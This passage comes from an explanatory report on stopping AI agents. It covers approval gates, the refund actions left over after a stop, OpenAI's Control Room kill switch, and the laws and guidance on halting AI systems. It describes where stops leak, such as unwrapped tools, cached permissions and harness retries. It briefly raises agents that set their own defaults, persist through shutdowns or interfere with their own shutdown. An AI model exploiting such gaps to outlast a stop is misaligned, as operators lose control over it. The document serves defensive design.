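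The zeros depend on marking the right actions. SoundGate lets an action through at once if it isn't marked as needing approval, even while another action is on hold. If a developer marks only the refund for the broken chair, the e-mail will still go out during the pause. If the developer marks both, the employee has to decide on both, because rejecting the refund doesn't reject the e-mail. The runs with and without the gate also differed in where the approval was attached. Without the gate, the approval request was on a different branch from the action, while with the gate, the action itself needed approval. Some of the improvement could therefore come from attaching the approval to the right action.

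The gate also worked against the other failures. LangGraph still restarted its node after a pause, but the gate blocked the repeated action. It also blocked actions from cancelled tools that kept running on worker threads.

Khan tested how the gate affects legitimate actions using 20 shop tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o. The gate released all 20 changes to data that the agent requested, adding a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change in conversations that lasted about 37 seconds. Even if those changes were a fair sample, 20 are too few to rule out a gate that blocks up to 14% of legitimate actions. The test approved every action immediately, so the delay doesn't include waiting for a human.

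A gate that saves each decision to disk before answering is slower, taking about 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate test. After a crash, it can use this record to recover which actions it has released and which runs it has cancelled. If the gate is unavailable, the wrapper blocks every action, so an outage stops all refunds.

Khan used several formal methods to check the gate's logic, including a search of about 75 million possible states. Testing and checking found two bugs, one of which let a held action go through twice if the agent requested it again with the approval requirement switched off. The proofs cover a model of the gate's logic, and Khan ran further tests to compare that model with the actual program.

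### Every action has to pass through the gate

These results apply only to actions that pass through the gate. The Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but a developer has to find every tool that needs it. If the developer misses one, that tool runs unchecked and raises no error.

To prevent this, Khan also used the operating system to restrict which addresses a tool could reach. A tool without a wrapper then fails with a network error the first time it tries to act, which is much easier to notice than an unchecked refund. The restrictions work only on Linux, and tools that act through shared files or memory need additional ones.

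The table shows how the gate would work in the original overnight example, assuming the escalation tool also cancels the run at the gate. A developer would have to set up that cancellation.

| Time | Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:59 | The client library resends the refund | Goes through | The resend happens inside a tool call that the gate has already released |
| 18:00 | The e-mail leaves the queue | Refused | The run is cancelled |
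| 18:02 | The model requests the refund again | Refused | The run is cancelled |
| 18:07 | The original request goes through | Goes through | The gate released it before the ticket |
| 02:00 | The nightly job submits the refund | Goes through | The job belongs to another department and doesn't use the gate |
| 03:00 | The harness replays the step | Refused | The run is cancelled |

The customer receives three refunds ($360) instead of five ($600). If the payment service also treated the original and the resend as the same request, the customer would receive two ($240).

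A cancelled run can't continue, so a refund that an employee approves at 09:00 the next morning needs a new run, and the gate won't link that refund to the earlier one. A developer could instead leave the run open and have the wrapper mark every action after the ticket as needing approval. The gate would then hold the e-mail and block the repeated refunds as duplicates.

### How many actions can still take effect

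A stop always takes some time to work. Suppose *F* calls are in flight when an operator orders the stop, agents can start at most *r* new calls per second, and no new call can start after a delay of *d* seconds. The number of residual actions *N* then has an upper limit:

N ≤ F + r × d

Every residual action comes from a call already in progress or from one that started during the delay. The formula assumes that each call causes at most one action.

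A large shop's agents might together issue at most one $200 refund every five seconds, or 0.2 per second. If four refunds are already being processed when a stop is ordered, and the stop takes 35 seconds to work, at most 4 + 0.2 × 35 = 11 refunds can still go through, for a total of $2,200.

If the operator stops only the model, the client library can still resend requests. If the library sends each call up to three times and the payment service can't detect repeats, the limit rises to 3 × 11 = 33 refunds, or $6,600.

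| Situation | Most refunds | Most money |
|---|---|---|
| The stop works immediately | 4 | $800 |
| The stop takes 35 seconds | 11 | $2,200 |
| The library may also send each call three times | 33 | $6,600 |
| The stop takes 35 seconds, after two minutes to notice the problem | 35 | $7,000 |
| Two minutes to notice, 35 seconds to stop, and three sends per call | 105 | $21,000 |

The system has to enforce the rate as a maximum. If 0.2 refunds per second is only an average and requests arrive at random, more than seven new refunds will start within 35 seconds about 40% of the time. Queued calls count as in flight if the harness will still send them. Scheduled jobs and replays need to be added separately, because they can start new calls long after the delay ends.

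### OpenAI's Control Room

The 35 seconds in this calculation is the maximum delay reported for Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track and stop models across the company's research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) lists how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
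2. Each time the job asks a model for output, it sends the ID along.
3. Before the model answers, the software that runs it asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room says no and the job receives no further output.

OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. Presumably, the software reuses a recent permission for a short time without checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

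CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. It adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results.

The main limitation for residual actions is that the job's own code keeps running. If a shop stopped its support agent this way, the model couldn't request another refund, but the harness could still send queued calls and the client library could still retry. The limit would then be 33 refunds, as in the earlier example. Control Room also wasn't built for shops. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers.

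Control Room and SoundGate both put the check at a point that everything has to pass through. According to Raj, OpenAI put its check in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code is spread across many projects and changes often. If Control Room is unavailable, all requests fail. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule first covered research on the most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, the equivalent of tools without a wrapper.

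Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have developed kill switches too, according to The Indian Express. A company that buys such a product should find out whether it stops the model, the harness or the action, because only a check on the action can stop a refund that the model has already requested.

### Limits on retries, spending and waiting

A retry budget limits how many extra requests an agent or a group of agents may send. In the earlier example, the library could send each of the 11 calls three times. If the shop allowed only two extra requests across all the calls, the maximum would fall from 33 refunds to 13 ($2,600). One component has to count the requests from every layer, because separate limits for the model, the queue worker and the library multiply. If a refund times out and the payment service can't detect repeats, the retry budget for that refund should be zero, and the agent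 should check whether it went through and then escalate.

A spending cap blocks refunds above a certain total, but it is easy to set at the wrong level. The shop in the example can pay out up to $144,000 an hour. An hourly cap that allowed this much would not prevent a loss of $6,600, while a much lower cap could block legitimate refunds at busy times.

Capping the total refund for each return works better. If the shop never refunds more than the price of the returned item, the 33 refunds fall to 11, one for each return. Those 11 can still be wrong if the agent should never have approved them.

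The cap also has to count pending refunds. In the overnight example, the original request is still pending when the client library resends the refund at 17:59. Counting only completed refunds would give a total of $0, so the cap would allow another $120. A refund with an unknown outcome should count as paid until someone confirms that it failed.

An expiry time makes a request invalid after a certain moment. If the 17:58 refund request is valid for five minutes, the payment service will refuse it at 18:07. The service has to check the time just before it pays, because a request can arrive in time and then expire while it waits in a queue.

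Expiry also sets a known limit on how late a request can take effect, which makes a lookup after that limit reliable. Shortly after 18:03, once a completed refund would be visible, the harness can check for the refund and safely request it again if it is missing.

A short expiry time will also reject some legitimate but slow refunds. With the delays in Li's simulation, a five-minute limit would have rejected more than half of the late requests. A real shop would have to measure its own delays.

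### Approving one exact action

An approval can release the wrong action if it doesn't specify all the important details. Suppose an employee approves a $120 refund for a broken chair, but the model changes the amount to $1,200 before the refund tool runs. If the approval gate identifies the refund only by its return number, it will accept the approval for either amount.

In SoundGate, each decision carries a code that prevents anyone without a secret key from forging the decision. The code covers the run, the action's key and the answer, so it protects the amount only if the action's key depends on the amount. Khan suggests hashing the tool's arguments as one way to create the action's key. A $1,200 request would then have a different key and need a new approval.

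A reworded note would change this key too, so a shop is better off with two identifiers. The return number shows whether the refund is a repeat, and a separate hash of the recipient, amount and currency shows whether it matches the approval. The software that sends the payment should calculate this hash from the actual request, because the model might supply a hash of a different request.

Even an exact approval can be out of date. The refund may still be for $120 to the same customer, but a colleague may have sent a replacement chair during the wait. The employee should see the current state of the order before deciding, and the approval should expire if the order changes.

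### What should happen if nobody answers

SoundGate holds an action indefinitely if nobody makes a decision. Khan also tested a small additional program that rejects a held action after a set time. In the test, the program rejected an action after half a second, and a later approval couldn't release it. If the program crashes, the action stays on hold.

With a 12-hour limit, a refund that went on hold at 17:58 would expire at 05:58. An employee who wanted to approve it at 09:00 would have to create a new request. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an old request from taking effect after everyone has forgotten about it.

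A company could also let an agent continue with a default answer when nobody replies. The software must then distinguish silence from a refusal to decide. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft that its designers consider ready for experiments and early pilots, requires a deliberate "I should not decide this" to look different from silence or a timeout. Without this distinction, an employee who declines to approve a refund and passes it to a manager could trigger the default answer.

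Software can also answer in place of the human. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* (2025), a guide to the company's automation software, describes an optional setting that stores people's answers to escalations. When a new escalation is very similar to an old one, the software can resolve it with the stored answer. Stored answers expire after three months, and employees can choose not to save an answer.

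The software compares texts by meaning and limits the stored question to 80 characters. "Refund $120 for a broken chair?" and "Refund $1,200 for broken chairs?" both fit within that limit and mean nearly the same thing except for the amount. If the software treated them as a match, an employee's answer from June could approve a much larger refund in August. An approval tied to exact details would not carry over to a different amount. Reusing answers is safer for questions such as which department handles a complaint, where a mistake does little harm.

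The best default depends on which mistake is easier to correct. The table compares the refund case with one in which a bank's agent suspects theft and asks whether to block a card.

| If nobody answers in time | Refund for a broken chair | Card that may be stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the action | The customer waits until morning | A thief can keep using the card |
| Keep holding it | The customer waits, and the request may become outdated | A thief can keep using the card |
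| Carry it out | The shop may not get a wrong payment back | The customer can't pay until the bank unblocks the card |

When no one responds, it is better to reject or hold the refund, but usually better to block the card than to wait. A company therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action. It should choose these defaults in advance, because an agent that sets its own could ensure that its preferred action goes ahead whenever no one is available.

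### When finishing or undoing is safer

Holding actions for approval takes up employees' time. If the shop has to approve 1,000 refunds a day and each decision takes two minutes, the decisions take about 33 hours a day, more than four full-time employees can cover. People under that pressure may approve requests without reading them. Khan notes that a gate can enforce a decision but can't make sure the decision is good.

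An agent that keeps running while an action is on hold can also draw wrong conclusions. It might look up the order, find no refund and tell the customer that the shop has refused it. Any further action still has to pass the gate, but a chat reply might not have to.

Stopping an agent is most dangerous partway through an action with several steps. Suppose an agent is moving $120 of store credit from a customer's old account to a new one, and the operator cancels the run just after the agent deducts the credit from the old account. The gate then blocks the agent from adding it to the new account, so the customer loses the credit.

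Many card payments have a similar problem. An authorisation first reserves the money, and a capture then takes it. Khan recommends a separate check for each step, with human approval usually required for the one that can't be reversed. If a person approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the reservation remains and someone has to cancel it.

| Situation when the stop arrives | Usually the safest response |
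|---|---|
| No part of the action has taken effect | Hold or refuse it |
| The card payment is authorised but not captured | Cancel the reservation |
| The store credit has left one account but hasn't reached the other | Finish if the transfer was correct, otherwise put the money back |
| The refund has gone out but the shop's records still list it as pending | Update the records so that the nightly job doesn't pay again |
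| It is unclear whether the refund has gone out | Hold everything and find out first |

Finishing or undoing something requires a program to act after the stop. SoundGate would block such an action if the request came from the cancelled run, even if the action only returned the money. The shop therefore needs a separate recovery run with a short list of permitted actions. The recovery should require an employee's approval if it moves money in a way the original plan didn't include.

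Each correction also needs its own key. Without one, if the recovery program adds the missing $120 to the old account, gets no reply and tries again, the customer ends up with $120 too much.

Khan compares SoundGate with Atomix, a system that treats tool calls as transactions. Atomix delays actions where possible, and if it has to abandon a transaction after an action has taken effect, it runs a compensating action. A compensating action works well for the store credit, because the shop controls both accounts. It helps less with an instant payment, which the shop can only ask the customer's bank to return, or with an e-mail that the customer has already read.

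## What do laws and official guidance require when an agent is stopped?

AI laws that deal with stopping mostly require someone to be able to interrupt a running system, suspend it or take it off the market. They don't specify what should happen to a refund the system has already requested. EU trading law goes further and requires firms to be able to cancel orders they have already sent.

*The Law of Stop* examines forty AI laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Of these, only the EU, South Korean and Vietnamese laws provide a way to stop a system in operation, while the others stop a service or a use of it. The survey doesn't cover every country, and it leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI.

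### Where an agent can be stopped

The table shows the six places where *The Law of Stop* says someone can halt an agent. A deployer is the company that uses the agent, such as the shop in the refund example.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The harness may retry, use another tool or find another route |
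| The server running the harness | Deployer or cloud company | The harness can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, because export controls only affect buying them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects in outside systems, and the power cut may damage the logs |

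According to the study, all six leave the same things behind: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." Even if the shop cut the power to its own servers, the refund in the payment company's queue could still go through at 18:07. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it leaves out the payment service, which is the only place that could still refuse the refund.

No single company controls all six places where an agent can be halted, and none of the forty instruments provides for a halt at several of them at once. A company may also have no say in a stop, as in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users.

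A legal power to stop an agent is of little use without the technical means to do so. *The Law of Stop* analyses 1,213 reported AI incidents and finds that in about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the reason was usually a lack of legal authority (506 of 632 cases), but for agents it was usually a lack of technical ability. These figures are uncertain because two language models did most of the classification, and a database of harmful incidents will miss many successful stops.

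### AI laws already adopted

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing the system can "intervene in the operation" or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an EU amendment had delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the second to AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group.

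Even where the duty applies, its reach is unclear because the Act doesn't define a safe state. On a narrow reading, an agent is in a safe state once its model and harness have stopped. On a broader reading, the agent must not leave anything half-finished, so store credit that has left one account must reach the other or be returned. The word "safe" favours the broader reading, since it would add little if any halt were enough. But the text refers to the system coming to a halt, so it is hard to apply to a request already in another company's queue.

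Safety rules for chemical plants are more specific. *The Law of Stop* explains that cutting the power to a plant can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent, so operators have to follow a written shutdown procedure in a set order. An agent could need such a procedure too, because if the shop revokes the agent's access token first, the harness may no longer be able to cancel a $120 card reservation.

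The AI Act also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running or that its pending actions have ended. Deployers must keep the system's logs, which could show that the agent requested a refund but not whether the payment company paid it.

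South Korea and Vietnam already have laws in force on stopping AI systems. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. *The Law of Stop* mentions no duty in either law to withdraw requests that the system has already sent.

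China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. The duty to remove content covers one kind of completed action, output the model has already produced, but it wouldn't require anyone to withdraw a payment.

### Proposals in the United States

According to *The Law of Stop*, no US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that would change this, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on 23 July 2026. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress had not passed it by early October. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* mentions a separate Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button".

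The House bill would require companies to be able to take four measures:

1. Stop inference, which means that the model produces no more output.
2. End users' access to the technology.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The requirement would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others, and only to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It is therefore aimed at large AI companies and the services built on their models, not at ordinary shops that are only their customers.

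The first three measures cut off the model or access to it. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and its definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously. A regulator might therefore also apply the fourth measure to a harness that the AI company runs. None of the four would require the AI company to withdraw a refund request that a customer's agent has already sent.

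The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these measures after certain incidents, including an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance, for example through an audit. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

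The notice to users may be the most useful of these duties for handling residual actions. A shop that learned of the shutdown in time could empty its own queues and ask its payment company about pending refunds. The audit would help less because it only checks compliance with the order. If the order was to stop inference, the company that received it could pass the audit while the shop's refund was still pending.

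The bill also calls for the Secretary to consider measures short of a shutdown, including moving an operation to a backup system. The backup could keep a hospital or a power grid running, but it could also repeat a refund, like the shop's backup program described earlier.

*The Law of Stop* proposes broader powers. In an emergency, a regulator could order the companies that carry an agent's requests to its tools to interrupt those requests. Each order would state the conditions for restarting and would expire after a short time unless renewed. Much like an admission gate, an order could stop a queued refund before it reached the payment service, but not after. Before the agent went into use, every company needed to carry out the stop would also have to agree to a plan for it.

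### Voluntary guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order directed federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

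The seventh practice is to "verify and strengthen containment" before agents resume their activity. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this means checking that the following work:

- the programs that monitor the agents
- the logs
- the lists of outside addresses that agents may contact
- the shutdown mechanisms
- any other layers of containment

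Senior managers should also be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts again.

These checks show whether the controls are ready for the next run, but not whether the last run left anything pending. If the shop restarted its agent at 18:05 with every control working, the agent could find no completed refund and request a second refund two minutes before the original went through. Before restarting, the shop would also need to account for each action from the old run, as in Zhu and Wang's procedure.

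Other parts of the guide come closer to this. The first practice advises organisations to identify and restrict "persistence mechanisms", which let activity continue through a shutdown or restart after it. The guide emphasises copies of the model and unmonitored use of it, but a cautious organisation could also list its scheduled jobs and helper agents. Inc. Russia reports that incident response should include revoking credentials and determining the extent of the damage, which could reveal a completed refund.

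The guide might not treat the late refund as an incident. It defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the operator's rules or controls, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. But the support agent requested the 18:07 refund as part of its normal work, before it escalated. The model's second request at 18:02 would fit this definition better if the shop had told the agent to leave the refund alone.

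TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the guide for omitting access tokens and other digital identities from its list of what to monitor. This omission matters most for helper agents with their own tokens. The article also recommends relying on logs kept by the systems that agents act on, and checking what an agent reports about its own actions. An effect log at the payment company would meet this recommendation.

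Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a company policy from 2022, calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. That time is part of the delay *d* in the formula for residual actions, so a deployer could use it to estimate how many refunds might still go out. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary and has no provision on stopping.

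### Trading rules that cover orders already sent

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. This requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Kill functionality*. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

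Suppose a faulty program has ordered 1,000 shares and bought 600 when the firm intervenes. Stopping the program prevents new orders, but the order for the other 400 shares stays open at the venue and could still be filled, so the firm also needs to cancel it. The firm would still own the 600 shares. The rule covers only what hasn't yet reached its commit point, so it could not have reversed Knight Capital's completed trades.

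A similar rule for agents would require the shop to be able to withdraw the original refund until the payment company paid it. The shop would also have to know whether the agent, a client library or the nightly job had sent each request.

The trading venue must also be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders, so cancellation doesn't depend on the faulty system working. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the venue must be able to do this when the firm asks and can't cancel the orders itself for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a regulator or the venue has ordered a suspension.

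Trading orders are easier to cancel than an agent's pending actions because a trading venue lists its open orders in an order book, and no such list exists for an agent's pending actions. Each order stays in the book until it is executed, is cancelled or expires, and the venue's records show whether a trade or a cancellation came first.

| | Order at a trading venue | Refund requested by an agent |
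|---|---|---|
| Where it can wait | The venue's order book | The harness, a client library, the payment company or another department's job list |
| Who can see everything that is pending | The venue, for orders in its book | Usually nobody |
| Who can cancel it | The firm or the venue | Whoever controls the place where it is waiting, if that system allows it |

A firm that trades at several venues has to combine their lists, and an order on its way to a venue isn't on any list yet. But the firm knows which venues it uses, and each must support cancellation. A payment company could offer something similar by letting the shop see all the refunds the company has accepted but not yet paid, and cancel them by return number. The shop could then have cancelled the 18:07 refund if it was already on the payment company's list. The nightly job's refund wouldn't appear there until 02:00.
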